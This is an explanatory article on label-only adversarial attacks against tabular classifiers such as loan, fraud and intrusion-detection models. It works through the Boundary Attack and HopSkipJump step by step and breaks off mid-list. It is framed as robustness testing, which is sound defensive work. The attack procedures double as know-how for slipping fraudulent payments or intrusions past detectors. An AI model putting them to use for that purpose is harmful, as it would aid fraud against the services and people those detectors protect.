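# Decision-based adversarial attacks on tabular classifiers: searching for the smallest change that flips a label

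## The problem: finding the nearest row with a different label when only labels are visible

A tabular classifier takes one row of a table, such as a loan application or the record of a network connection, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse", or "fraud" or "legitimate". Some columns hold numbers and others hold categories, such as housing status. A decision-based adversarial attack, also called a hard-label attack, submits rows to the classifier, sees only the labels, and searches for the smallest edit to a given row that changes its label. Model testers use the size of that edit to measure robustness, and a tiny edit means the model is fragile at that row.

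The original row is the row under attack. An adversarial row is any valid row that receives the label the attacker wants, and its distance from the original row is the perturbation size. In a query, the attacker sends one row to the classifier and receives its label. The number of queries matters because a live service may limit them or monitor for suspicious series of them.

### A small loan model

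An invented loan model with three columns makes the problem concrete. Income and debt are in thousands, and housing is either "rent" or "own". The model approves an application if at least one of these conditions holds:

- income is at least 50 and housing is "rent";
- income is at least 36 and housing is "own";
- debt is at most 8.

The original row has income 30, debt 20 and housing "rent". It meets none of the conditions, so the model refuses it. To put edits to different columns on one scale, divide each numeric difference by 10 and count a change of housing as 1. Each condition then has a cheapest way of meeting it:

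| Edit | Adversarial row (income, debt, housing) | Size of each change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 50, 20, rent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Raise income and change housing | 36, 20, own | 0.6 and 1 | 1.6 |
| Pay down debt | 30, 8, rent | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the sum as the distance, paying down debt is the smallest edit that works. (Euclidean distance would put the home-owner's row at about 1.17 and make it the nearest, so the choice of distance matters even here.)

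The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes. For applicants with debt above 8, it lies at income 50 for renters and income 36 for owners. For applicants below those incomes, it lies at debt 8. Because there is no value between "rent" and "own", each housing status has its own separate boundary, and a search that adjusts only income and debt can reach only the boundary for the housing status it started with.

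### Gradients, scores and labels

How an attacker can search depends on what they can see of the model. An attacker with access to gradients can calculate how a slight change in each column would alter the model's loss, the numerical error that training is meant to reduce. This requires a differentiable model and access to its internals. An attacker with access to scores sees a probability for each label. If raising income by 1 moves the probability of approval from 0.31 to 0.33, the attacker learns that raising income helps, even though the application is still rejected.

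Labels alone give the attacker much less information than scores would. Suppose the attacker raises income by 1 twice and gets "refused" both times. Until the label flips, the attacker can't tell whether raising income is helping. Labels change only at the decision boundary, so label-only methods concentrate their queries near it.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use. Besides the three levels above, they listed transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes the result also works on the real one. They preferred these names to "white-box" and "oracle" because a word like "oracle" doesn't specify what the attacker sees. "Black-box" is similarly unclear. For their systematic review in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and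 colleagues (2025) use a classification in which black-box attackers can observe only inputs and outputs, but the outputs may be scores or bare labels. A claim that a model withstood "black-box attacks" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which kind of output the attacker saw.

### What the attack minimises

Write x for the original row, x′ for a candidate row, f for the classifier and d for the distance. The task is:

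minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ valid

The minimal perturbation is the smallest value that any valid adversarial row attains. In the targeted version, the attacker wants one particular label t, and the label condition becomes f(x′) = t. This differs from the untargeted version only when there are more than two labels, and it is then often closer to what an attacker would want. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a four-class network intrusion detector in which label 0 means harmless traffic. For their targeted runs, they took the 737 of 1,000 sampled records that did not have label 0 and tried to get the detector to label each one 0, so a change from one intrusion label to another would not have counted.

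Papers define a label flip in different ways. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025), whose attack is built for tabular data, requires a label other than the true one. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) requires a label other than the one the model gave the original row, as in the formula above. The two conditions are equivalent when the model classified the original row correctly. When it did not, the original row already satisfies the true-label condition at distance zero, and averaging these zeros with the other distances mixes the model's accuracy into a measure of its stability. Comparing with f(x) avoids this and needs no true labels.

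Neither version requires the new label to be a mistake. Brendel and colleagues explain in a footnote that "adversarial" means only that the input meets the attacker's criterion. An applicant who pays off 12,000 of debt perhaps ought to get the loan. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the reverse case, in which changing one column from "employed" to "unemployed" leads to a reasonable refusal. They also report an argument by Kireev and colleagues that this hardly matters for tabular data, since the threat is real whenever an adversary gets what they want with a feasible row, whatever the correct label has become. That argument is persuasive for fraud, but for a general robustness figure it is safer to treat the minimal perturbation as a distance to the decision boundary and to judge separately whether the classifier was wrong to change the label there.

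Validity is a stricter requirement for table rows than for images. A valid row is one that the application could receive, with whole numbers where the column needs them, existing categories, and no edits to columns that cannot change. Silva and colleagues ran two label-only attacks designed for images, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on their detector with and without such rules. Without the rules, HopSkipJump changed the predicted label of 81.8% of the 1,000 records, but columns that should hold only 0 or 1 held values as large as 247,739. When the testers forced the results back into valid form, the share fell to 42.9% for HopSkipJump and from 68.8% to 9.4% for the Boundary Attack.

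The low figures don't prove that the model is robust either. The repair came only after each search finished, so it could undo a success that a search confined to valid rows might have kept. A2PM, a method designed for tabular data, changed the label of 89.2% of the same records using only permitted values, so valid adversarial rows existed for most of them, and the adapted image attacks mostly missed these rows.

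### Why a result is only an upper bound

Suppose an attack on the loan model returns the row with income 50, which has a perturbation size of 2.0. This shows only that the minimal perturbation is at most 2.0. The true minimum is 1.2, so a tester who reported 2.0 as the model's robustness at the original row would overstate it by two thirds.

The search may stop there because the row is a local minimum, where no small permitted move produces a closer adversarial row, although closer ones exist elsewhere. Lowering the income a little changes the label back to a refusal, and changing the debt a little moves the row further from the original. Switching housing to "own" raises the size of the change to 3.0, because the income stays at 50. To reach the home-owner's row at 1.6, the search would have to accept a worse row first and then cut the income by 14.

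Xiao and colleagues point out that solving the minimisation exactly is usually intractable, so an attack can offer only a feasible solution, with no guarantee that it is small. They ran Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, on one image of a handwritten digit from many random starting directions. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 against a neural network and from 0.5 to 1.5 against gradient-boosted decision trees. A tester who ran the attack once on the trees could therefore have reported a distance three times as large as another tester's for the same model and input. The factor of three comes from a single image and will not carry over to a loan table, but its cause probably will, since the boundary of a tree model is made of many flat pieces with corners where a local search can get stuck.

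In the intrusion tests, the unrestricted Boundary Attack changed the label of 73.7% of the records when it aimed at label 0, but only 68.8% when any other label would do. Silva and colleagues note this as a curiosity. Any row that reaches a chosen new label has also left its old one, so every solution to the targeted attack also solves the untargeted one. Untargeted solutions therefore existed for at least 73.7% of the records, and the untargeted search failed to find some of them.

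With labels alone, proving that no closer row exists means checking every closer row. The loan model has two numeric columns and one category. If it accepts only whole thousands, there are 269 rows other than the original within a distance below 1.2, and 269 queries would show that the model classifies them all as refusals. With twenty whole-number columns on the same scale, the same radius contains about 17 billion rows, and with continuous columns no finite list of labels is enough. Ruling out closer rows then requires knowledge of the model's structure, which exact solvers for trees use.

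The same asymmetry affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked rows for which the search found an adversarial row, usually within a size limit. A rate of 40% means that at least 40% of the attacked rows are vulnerable within that limit, and the other 60% may or may not be.

### Why labels suit tree ensembles

Much tabular work uses tree ensembles, most commonly random forests and gradient-boosted trees. These classifiers combine many decision trees by adding their outputs or taking a vote. The loan model can be drawn as one small tree that checks whether debt is at most 8, then whether housing is "own", then whether income passes the threshold for that housing status. Every path ends in a leaf with a constant answer. Raising income from 30 to 31 changes nothing, but at 50 the answer jumps. The gradient with respect to income is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined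 at the threshold. An ensemble of hundreds of trees has many more thresholds, but its output is still constant between them.

Scores do not rescue a method that tries to reconstruct the gradient from them. Zeroth Order Optimization, or ZOO, moves each column j by a small amount h and computes

(loss after the move − loss before it) / h

as its estimate of the slope. Unless the move happens to cross a threshold in one of the trees, the two losses are equal and the estimate is zero. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on phishing and network intrusion data. They summarised each attack by a robustness index: the model's accuracy under attack, averaged while the permitted change per column grows from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. A lower index means that the attack did more damage. Their results for XGBoost, a widely used implementation of boosted trees,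 were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | ZOO (gradient estimated from scores) | HopSkipJump (labels only) | Square Attack (random search on scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Running only ZOO on the phishing model would have made it look almost perfectly robust. In a separate test on the same data, running ZOO for ten times as many steps left the index unchanged at 0.920. HopSkipJump did better on all four datasets with less information, because it searches for places where the label flips, and a model whose output changes in steps has many of them.

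Square Attack, in the last column, reads scores but estimates no gradient, and it beat HopSkipJump every time, so these results give only limited support for relying on labels. Estimating a slope from scores is what fails on trees, and a tester who has scores should also try an attack that uses them some other way. The comparison is also rough, because query budgets differed between the attacks, HopSkipJump was run on 120 test rows and the others on 300, and none of the attacks had to produce valid rows. On the random forest for UNSW-NB15, ZOO even did slightly more damage than HopSkipJump (0.806 against 0.844).

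The main argument for using only labels is that every classifier returns them, so one procedure covers a boosted ensemble, a neural network and a score with hand-written rules on top. Xiao and colleagues recommend decision-based attacks as a universal test for this reason. A model also can't look safer against these attacks just by hiding its gradient. Brendel and colleagues showed this on networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes gradients vanish and so makes gradient attacks fail. On handwritten digits, their label-only attack got a median squared distance of 0.0042 per pixel against the distilled network and 0.0036 against the ordinary one, so distillation had barely moved the decision boundary. Trees also make gradient attacks fail, though not by design.

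### Origin and use

Modern work on label-only attacks starts with the Boundary Attack. Earlier label-only methods applied only to linear classifiers or to classifiers for which one of the two labels fills a convex region. The Boundary Attack needs no such assumption. It begins at an input that already has a different label and moves along the boundary towards the original. On image networks it found perturbations about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks, but it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image on one large network. Brendel and colleagues tested it only on images.

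Researchers have been slow to apply label-only attacks to tabular models. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature in early 2025 and found 53 studies proposing 61 attacks on tabular models. They class 32 of the attacks as black-box, 23 as white-box and 6 as grey-box, where the attacker has partial knowledge. They don't count label-only attacks separately, but their tables list at least three attacks that build on the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump. Cartella and colleagues (2021) proposed two of these for fraud detection, and Pandey and colleagues (2023) proposed one for financial models that first uses a generative network to pick out vulnerable columns. A few other attacks may also need only labels, such as one that trains an agent by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise.

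Three of 61 is about 5%, but that figure covers only new attacks. Most testers use existing attacks, and the review left out studies that do so. Ready-made versions of these attacks are easy to get. The Boundary Attack has been in the Foolbox library since its publication, and Silva and colleagues package it with HopSkipJump in a tool for tabular models.

The people who run these tests mostly work in fields where someone has a motive to cheat the model. Of the 53 studies, 19 concern cybersecurity and 5 concern finance, including credit scoring and card fraud. A fraud team wants to know whether a payment of 101 euros passes where 100 did not. A security team wants to know how little an intruder must alter a connection to get it past the detector. Attacks adapted for these users add rules about the columns. The version of HopSkipJump in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and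 Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) takes a list of columns that must not change and a set of constraints for each of the others. It applies these rules from the first step, when it is still searching for any row with a different label.

### The steps of an attack

Most decision-based attacks on tables go through the same stages. The attack by Kazoom and colleagues is typical. It widens its random edits until the label flips, halves the gap between the last row that kept the original label and the first that didn't, then moves single columns back towards their original values as long as the new label holds. They claim only that the result is a local minimum. On the loan model, an attack with a final check added would run as follows.

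1. **Distance.** Fix how to measure an edit and which rows count as valid. Here numeric differences are divided by 10, a change of housing counts 1, and the parts add up.
2. **Starting row.** Find a first adversarial row, however distant. Income 60, debt 20 and "rent" gets an approval at size 3.0.
3. **Boundary.** Close in on the place where the label changes. Halfway back, at income 45, the model refuses; at 52.5 it approves; at 48.75 it refuses. The search narrows to income 50, at size 2.0.
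4. **Refinement.** Look for small moves that keep the approval and shorten the distance. From this row there are none.
5. **Check.** Test whether 2.0 is anywhere near the minimum, for example by starting again somewhere else. From income 30, debt 5 and "rent", the same halving ends at debt 8, and the perturbation size drops to 1.2.

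## Choosing the distance and the rows that count as valid

Any of the three candidate rows in the loan example can be the nearest, depending on how the tester measures distance. The candidates are the income row (50, 20, rent), the owner row (36, 20, own) and the debt row (30, 8, rent). On the scale used so far, the debt row has the smallest sum of changes. If the money is left in thousands, the sums are 20, 7 and 12 respectively, so the owner row is nearest. If incomes in the lender's data have a standard deviation of 25 and debts one of 8, dividing the income and debt differences by those figures gives sums of 0.8, 1.24 and 1.5, so the income row is nearest.

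Before searching for the closest row that flips the label, someone must decide how large a change in income is equivalent to a given change in debt, and how much distance a change of category adds. This problem is rare in image attacks because all pixels share one scale.

Testers usually scale numeric columns using statistics from the data. Standardising divides each column by its standard deviation, so a change of 1 equals one standard deviation. Min-max scaling divides by the column's range, so a change of 1 runs from the lowest value to the highest. Outliers distort both scales by making ordinary changes look small. Under min-max scaling, one applicant with an income of 10 million would shrink a rise from 30,000 to 50,000 to about 0.002. Neither method sets a distance between categories.

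### The four norms

Once the columns have a scale, four distances are in common use:

- L0 is the number of columns that changed.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

With money divided by 10 and a housing change counted as 1, except in the last line, they rank the loan rows as follows:

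| Distance | Income row | Owner row | Debt row | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | income and debt rows tie |
| L1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | debt row |
| L2 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 1.20 | owner row |
| L∞ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | owner row |
| L2 with one-hot housing | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.20 | debt row |

The last line comes from the encoding. One-hot encoding turns "rent" into (1, 0) and "own" into (0, 1), so a swap changes two columns by 1 each and adds 2 under the square root instead of 1. The owner row's distance grows from 1.17 to 1.54 and it is no longer the closest, although nobody decided that housing should count for more. If the one-hot columns are multiplied by 1/√2 before taking the L2 distance, the swap adds 1 again. Even with one housing column, dividing money by 11 instead of 10 puts the debt row closer, at 1.09 against 1.14 for the owner row.

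L0 suits cases where each column must be falsified separately, as with a payslip and a title deed. It ignores the size of each change, so changing income by 50 counts the same as changing it by 5,000. L1 adds up the changes across columns, which makes sense when all the edits draw on the same time or money. L2 is the usual choice in image work and gives small changes little weight. Changing a hundred columns by 0.1 each gives an L2 distance of 1, the same as changing one column by 1, so minimising L2 does little to keep columns unchanged. L∞ suits measurement error, where every field may be slightly off, but it ignores how many fields changed.

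Researchers disagree about using L2 on tables that mix numeric and categorical columns. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, chose it because they consider it suitable for both. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* argues that L2 and L∞ are meaningful only when every column is numeric and on the same scale. That objection is right about L2 with default settings. Under ordinary one-hot encoding, changing one category moves a row by √2, or about 1.41, so no category could change within the limit of 0.5 that Simonetto and colleagues set for every dataset. L2 can work on mixed columns, but only if someone deliberately chooses how far apart categories should be.

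### Mixed, weighted and cost-based distances

Gower's distance avoids the encoding problem. It gives each column a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. A numeric column's score is its change divided by its range, and a categorical column's score is 1 if the category changed and 0 if it did not. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) suggest it for mixed data in *TabAttackBench*, though they did not use it in their tests. If incomes in the lender's data span 200 and debts span 100, the income row is at a distance of 0.10/3 = 0.033, the debt row at 0.040 and the owner row at 0.343.

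This distance has no units and doesn't depend on how the model encodes categories. The drawback is that changing a category, such as housing, adds as much distance as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. An attack that minimises this distance will therefore avoid changing categories whenever it can. A tester can give categorical columns a lower weight, but must then justify that weight.

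Ballet and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, weight the columns by importance. As He and colleagues describe the method, it multiplies each change by the column's weight before taking the norm:

‖(x′ − x) ⊙ v‖

Here ⊙ multiplies column by column, and v holds the absolute correlation of each numeric column with the label. The weighting is meant to push edits into columns that a human checker is less likely to look at. With weights of 0.6 for income and 0.3 for debt, the income row measures 1.2 and the debt row 0.36. The owner row has no size because the method drops categorical columns.

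Correlation is a crude guide to importance. A column with zero correlation costs nothing to change by any amount, yet a tree ensemble may depend on it heavily, for instance when very low and very high values are both risky. (SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the columns, can also serve as weights; the section on categorical and integer features covers them.)

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) measure an edit by its cost to the attacker instead of by similarity, and keep the attack within a budget. They also count what the attacker stands to gain. An applicant has no reason to pay off 12,000 of debt to get a loan worth 5,000 to them, however close the edited row is to the original. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change, since borrowing another 12,000 is easier than repaying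 it. This is probably the most meaningful measure for fraud, but someone has to specify what each change costs.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, based their edit costs on interviews with experts on card fraud. On a scale from 0 to 100, hiding the network address scores 3, faking the location 4, shifting the time of the payment up to 18, and changing the amount up to 26. Replacing only the card's identifier scores 33, and using a completely different card scores 49. They call the values illustrative, and the scores rank the edits but don't measure their cost in money.

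The choice of units matters here too. The penalty for a delay grows with the logarithm of its length in milliseconds, so a one-hour delay gets about 75% of the penalty for a one-week delay. If the delay were measured in hours, the same formula would give about 14%.

### Which rows count as valid

A distance ranks rows, but it doesn't exclude impossible ones. Simonetto and colleagues use four kinds of rule for that:

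- Immutability lists the columns an attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth.
- Boundaries set the lowest and highest values, so that debt cannot be negative.
- Type says whether a column takes continuous values, whole numbers or categories.
- Feature relationships tie columns together. If the loan table also had a debt-to-income column, it would have to equal debt divided by income.

The rules that define a valid row can be written in a small formal language with constants, arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". A rule can also refer to the original row, for example to say that an account may get older but not younger. The number of rules varies widely between datasets. One phishing dataset with 63 columns has 14 rules, and one botnet dataset has 360.

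Requiring valid rows changes which attacks look strong. Simonetto and colleagues tested attacks on 20 combinations of dataset and neural network, counting invalid results as failures. Across all of them, LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, found valid adversarial rows for only three original rows. CAPGD, a gradient attack that takes the validity rules into account, found them for more than 6,500. On the botnet data, CAPGD failed against all five networks, while an evolutionary search called MOEVA cut the accuracy of one of them from 96.1% to zero.

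Constrained Adaptive Attack runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. CAPGD uses the model's gradient, so the full attack needs more than labels. But the rules for which rows count as valid don't depend on the model, so a label-only attack can use them unchanged.

Engineered columns, which a system computes from raw data, need more than a list of rules. Melo and colleagues' fraud model used about 250 of them, such as the number of payments a card made in the last 24 hours. A fraudster controls the payment but cannot set the count directly. If an attack raises the count from 5 to 12, seven other payments have to move into the 24-hour window, which changes other counts too.

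Melo and colleagues edit the raw columns and then update the columns calculated from them. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card spent 1,200 in the last hour and the current payment drops from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Moving a payment in time is harder because different payments then fall inside the window. For large groups, such as all payments to a big merchant, they look up the average value at the new hour. For small groups, they use a regression model and discard the columns it predicts badly. Attacks that included shifts in time took four times as long to run.

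A tester who queries the model directly has to calculate the engineered columns the same way the live service does, or the attack will search among rows that no payment could produce. An attacker who submits payments to the service can skip this step because the service computes those columns.

Melo and colleagues also measure the distance on raw columns only, to avoid counting one edit several times. In a loan table with a debt-to-income column, paying down debt changes both the debt column and the ratio, and a distance over all columns would count both changes.

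### Rejecting, projecting or repairing

Label-only attacks designed for images change every column by small fractional amounts, so they constantly produce invalid rows when applied to tables. An attack can reject an invalid row, project it onto the nearest valid one, or repair the columns that depend on others.

Rejecting a row means discarding it without querying the classifier. This works for simple limits, such as a debt that must not fall below zero, but fails when columns must satisfy an equation. A random change to income, debt and the debt-to-income ratio will almost never leave the ratio equal to debt divided by income, so the attack would reject nearly every row.

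Projecting a row cuts each value back to its column's limits, rounds it where necessary and restores the columns that must not change. The tabular versions of the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* do this during the search. The attack has to query the row after projecting it, because projection can change the label. If the loan form took income only in steps of 5, an approved home-owner's income of 37 would round to 35, and the application would be rejected. Rounding can also stall the search, since a trial move from 30 to 32 would round back to 30.

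Repairing recalculates dependent columns. When a rule has the form f = ψ, where f is a column and ψ is a formula over other columns, CAPGD sets f to the value of ψ after each step. In the extended loan table, if a step lowered debt from 20 to 8, the repair would change the ratio from 0.67 to 0.27. Repair handles only equations. For other rules, CAPGD subtracts a penalty from the loss it maximizes, and the penalty grows the further the row is from meeting the rule. A label-only attack has no access to the loss, so for these rules it usually has to reject the row or project it.

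Sometimes a column depends on others, but the formula is unknown. The tabular HopSkipJump handles four such columns in a dataset of intensive-care patients, including two parts of a clinical severity score. It uses regression models trained on ordinary patients to predict each of these columns from the rest of the row, and the prediction serves as the repair. Because the predictions are typical values, a patient with an unusual score gets a more usual one even if the attack barely changed anything else, and that shift adds to the perturbation size. The method also can't handle circular dependencies between columns.

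All three approaches assume that the attacker knows the rules, but someone who sees only labels may not. A live service might respond to an invalid row with an error message, which uses a query but reveals a rule, or it might label the row anyway. When measuring robustness, missing rules make the minimal perturbation look too small because impossible rows count as valid, and overly strict rules make it look too large because they exclude possible rows. A tester who works for the model's owner should get the full list of rules instead of guessing. In the same study, a domain expert decided which columns an attacker could edit, and the number ranged from 9 of 23 in one dataset to 109 of 115 in another.

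### How gradient attacks treat categories

The distance assigned to a category change and the way categories are encoded can determine whether an attack tries changing them at all. He et al. ran five gradient attacks on 11 datasets, three of which have both numeric and categorical columns. They attacked logistic regression and three neural networks, but did not test tree ensembles or label-only attacks. They min-max scaled the numeric columns and one-hot encoded the categorical ones. Three of the attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) limit the largest change in any column, and the other two (C&W and DeepFool) aim for a small L2 distance.

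Besides the attack success rate, they measured four properties from their earlier work, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2025). Proximity is the L2 distance, and sparsity is the share of columns that changed. Deviation is how often the altered row is a statistical outlier. Sensitivity divides each change by the column's standard deviation, so changes to columns that vary little count for more.

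On the neural networks, every attack except PGD changed at most 1% of the categorical columns. In a dataset on electricity prices with seven numeric and seven categorical columns after encoding, FGSM and BIM changed 99% of the numeric columns and none of the categorical ones. Attacks like these would never find the owner row in the loan example, so their results mostly describe robustness to numeric edits.

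PGD changed about half of the categorical columns, and on logistic regression FGSM and BIM also changed 40% to 52%. In the Adult census data, eight categorical features fill 99 one-hot columns, so swapping the category in all eight would change only 16 columns, or 16%. The maximum for the other two mixed datasets is 32% and 29%. For half the columns to change, many rows must have contained fractions of categories or several categories at once. The random starting point is a likelier explanation for PGD's changes, because it disturbs the categorical columns before the search begins, than the projection step, which He and colleagues credit with finding a way through the categories.

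An average distance should cover only successful attacks and be reported with the success rate. C&W produced the rows closest to the originals on most datasets, but on one speech dataset with logistic regression, its average distance was zero and it had changed 0% of the columns, which means it left the rows unchanged.

He and colleagues also combine the four properties into one score using a harmonic mean, where lower is better. They chose it so that a weakness on any one property would show. But a harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest value, and small values are good here, so one excellent result hides three poor ones. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01, 1, 1 and 1 is about 0.04. The separate measurements are therefore more useful than the combined score.

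### Whether close rows look ordinary

A row can be close and valid but still combine values that don't normally occur together. He et al. test for this with Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between columns into account. Suppose income and debt both have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8. Paying off 12 of debt while income stays the same goes against the usual pattern, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2.0, compared with 1.2 if the columns were uncorrelated. On the Adult data, nearly all results from FGSM, BIM and PGD were outliers by this measure, compared with 14% to 34% for C&W. Some of that gap may come from the broken one-hot groups.

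*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* studies the same question using label-only attacks on tree ensembles. The researchers trained XGBoost, LightGBM, gradient boosting and random forest models on three datasets: Twitter users labelled hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and video transmissions. They ran the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, along with five transfer attacks that used a substitute neural network. Four of the transfer attacks edited the columns most important to a helper model, and the fifth edited randomly chosen columns.

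They then checked whether the successful adversarial rows looked anomalous, using two detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that end up alone after few splits. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary rows, and it flags rows that it rebuilds badly. The researchers trained a separate detector for each class and compared each adversarial row with ordinary rows of its new class. An applicant who looks normal among refusals may look odd among approvals. The detectors flagged these shares:

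| Data | Ordinary rows (false alarms) | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer attacks on important columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 0.7–5.0% | forest 100%, autoencoder 50% | about 50% on two models, less on the other two | 0–25% |
| Intensive care | 3.1–3.6% | forest 95–97%, autoencoder 50–78% | forest 20–30%, autoencoder mostly under 15% | under 30% |
| Video | 0.1–1.5% | at most 20–25% | slightly lower | close to 0% |

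The number of edited columns is a better clue to these detection rates than distance alone. On the Twitter and intensive-care data, HopSkipJump usually reached a smaller L2 distance than most of the transfer attacks, but on the Twitter data the detectors caught it more often. The label-only attacks on the Twitter data changed about 103 columns per row and the transfer attacks about 7, as expected, since L2 penalizes small changes only lightly. The autoencoder also flagged some transfer-attack rows that had a very small L2 distance.

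The Boundary Attack may have done poorly partly because it ran so briefly. It averaged about 300 queries per row on the Twitter data and between 900 and 3,500 on the intensive-care data, against roughly 120,000 for HopSkipJump on both. On the video data, where it used nearly 60,000, the detectors flagged at most a quarter of its rows. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the short runs were responsible, but a row from an unfinished search is a poor guide to what the nearest adversarial row looks like.

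The researchers also used SHAP to measure each column's contribution to the prediction, instead of checking the row's values. They flagged a row if any contribution fell outside the range found in ordinary rows. For HopSkipJump against the random forest on the video data, this check caught none of the rows when the range came from all classes together, and 87.6% when it came from the new class alone.

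Whether an odd-looking row should count depends on the purpose of the test. If the service has an anomaly detector in front of the model, a row that the detector blocks is no use to an attacker. The tester can then add the detector to the validity rules, so that a row counts only if the detector accepts it as an ordinary member of its new class. This extra rule can increase the minimal perturbation but cannot reduce it. If nothing screens the inputs, the odd row still gets its new label and should count.

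## Reaching the decision boundary and moving along it

Suppose the attacker has a starting row and changes only numeric columns, so housing in the loan model stays at "rent". The starting row is usually much too far from the original row. The attack therefore searches between the two rows for the point where the label changes, then moves along the boundary to get closer to the original row.

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are the two standard algorithms for reaching the decision boundary and moving along it. Both minimise Euclidean distance in their basic form, so the loan distances here are also Euclidean, with money divided by 10. The nearest approved renter is the debt row, at a distance of 1.20. The owner row is closer, at 1.17, but the search can't reach it while housing stays fixed.

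### Bisection

Bisection starts with two rows that have different labels and queries the row halfway between them. The halfway row replaces whichever end has the same label, which halves the gap. If the gap is D at the start, shrinking it to a tolerance τ takes about

log2(D/τ)

queries. The attack returns the end with the new label, since the other end isn't adversarial.

For a starting row with income 60 and debt 20, D is 3.0. It takes nine queries to locate the income threshold to within 100 units of currency, and fifteen to locate it to within 1.

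Bisection needs few queries to be precise, but default settings can stop it too early on a small table. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) ties the tolerance to the number of columns d. For Euclidean distance, its bisection stops once the gap is at most d^(−3/2) of its initial length. This takes 18 halvings for a small colour image with 3,072 values, seven for a table with 20 numeric columns, and only two for the loan model, which has two columns. Starting from income 60, the search would query 45 and then 52.5, where it would stop and report a distance of 2.25, although the threshold is at 2.0. Choosing the tolerance from the units of the columns is safer.

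A line can also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one crossing. Suppose the loan model also approved renters with incomes from 38 to 40, which an ensemble might learn from a few training rows. Bisection from income 60 would query 45, where the model refuses the loan, and then converge on the crossing at 50. It would miss the approval at 38, which is 0.8 from the original row. Fourteen queries spaced 2 apart along the line would have found it.

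Randomness in the classifier can also disrupt the binary search, because one misleading label sends it into the wrong half of the interval. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump became unstable against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around each input, and they fixed this by loosening the search tolerance to 0.01.

### The Boundary Attack

Bisection only moves a row along one line. From income 70 and debt 5, it ends at income 50 and debt 12.5, which is 2.136 from the original row. Part of that distance comes from an unnecessary change in debt, because an applicant with an income of 50 gets the loan even if the debt stays at 20. To remove that change, the attack has to move along the boundary.

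The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. As Brendel and colleagues describe it, each round works like this:

1. Draw a random number for each column from a normal distribution, and scale the resulting step to a fraction δ of the current distance.
2. Project the new row onto the sphere around the original row, so that the distance stays the same, and clip any value that falls outside its column's range. Query the result.
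3. If it is adversarial, move it towards the original row by a fraction ε of the distance and query it again.
4. If it is still adversarial, make it the current row. If either query fails, keep the old row and draw again.

With two columns, the sphere is a circle, and a sideways step can go only two ways. From income 50 and debt 12.5, a step of 0.2 one way gives income 49.2 and debt 10.7, which the model refuses. The other way gives income 50.6 and debt 14.4, which it approves. Moving the approved row 2% closer to the original gives income 50.2 and debt 14.5, which is still approved, and reduces the distance to 2.093. A move of 4% would have lowered the income to 49.8, and the model would have refused the row.

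The attack adjusts δ and ε as it runs. A smooth boundary looks flat up close, so about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more do, it increases δ. It raises ε when moves towards the original row often succeed and lowers it when they mostly fail. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

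This scheme needs little tuning, but a failed step provides almost no information, which helps explain why the attack uses so many queries. It can also get stuck in local minima. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended in two different minima, which happened to be at similar distances. On the loan model, runs with small steps would end at 2.00 or 1.20, depending on which threshold they reached first.

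### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump puts the failed steps to use. Each label near the boundary gives a little information about which way the boundary faces, and many labels together give an estimate of its normal, the direction at right angles to it. Iteration t has four stages:

1. Bisect between the current row and the original row x to get a boundary row x_t.
2. Query B random rows at a distance δ from x_t. From their labels, estimate the normal that points into the adversarial region.
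3. Move from x_t along this normal by ‖x_t − x‖/√t. If the new row isn't adversarial, halve the step until it is.
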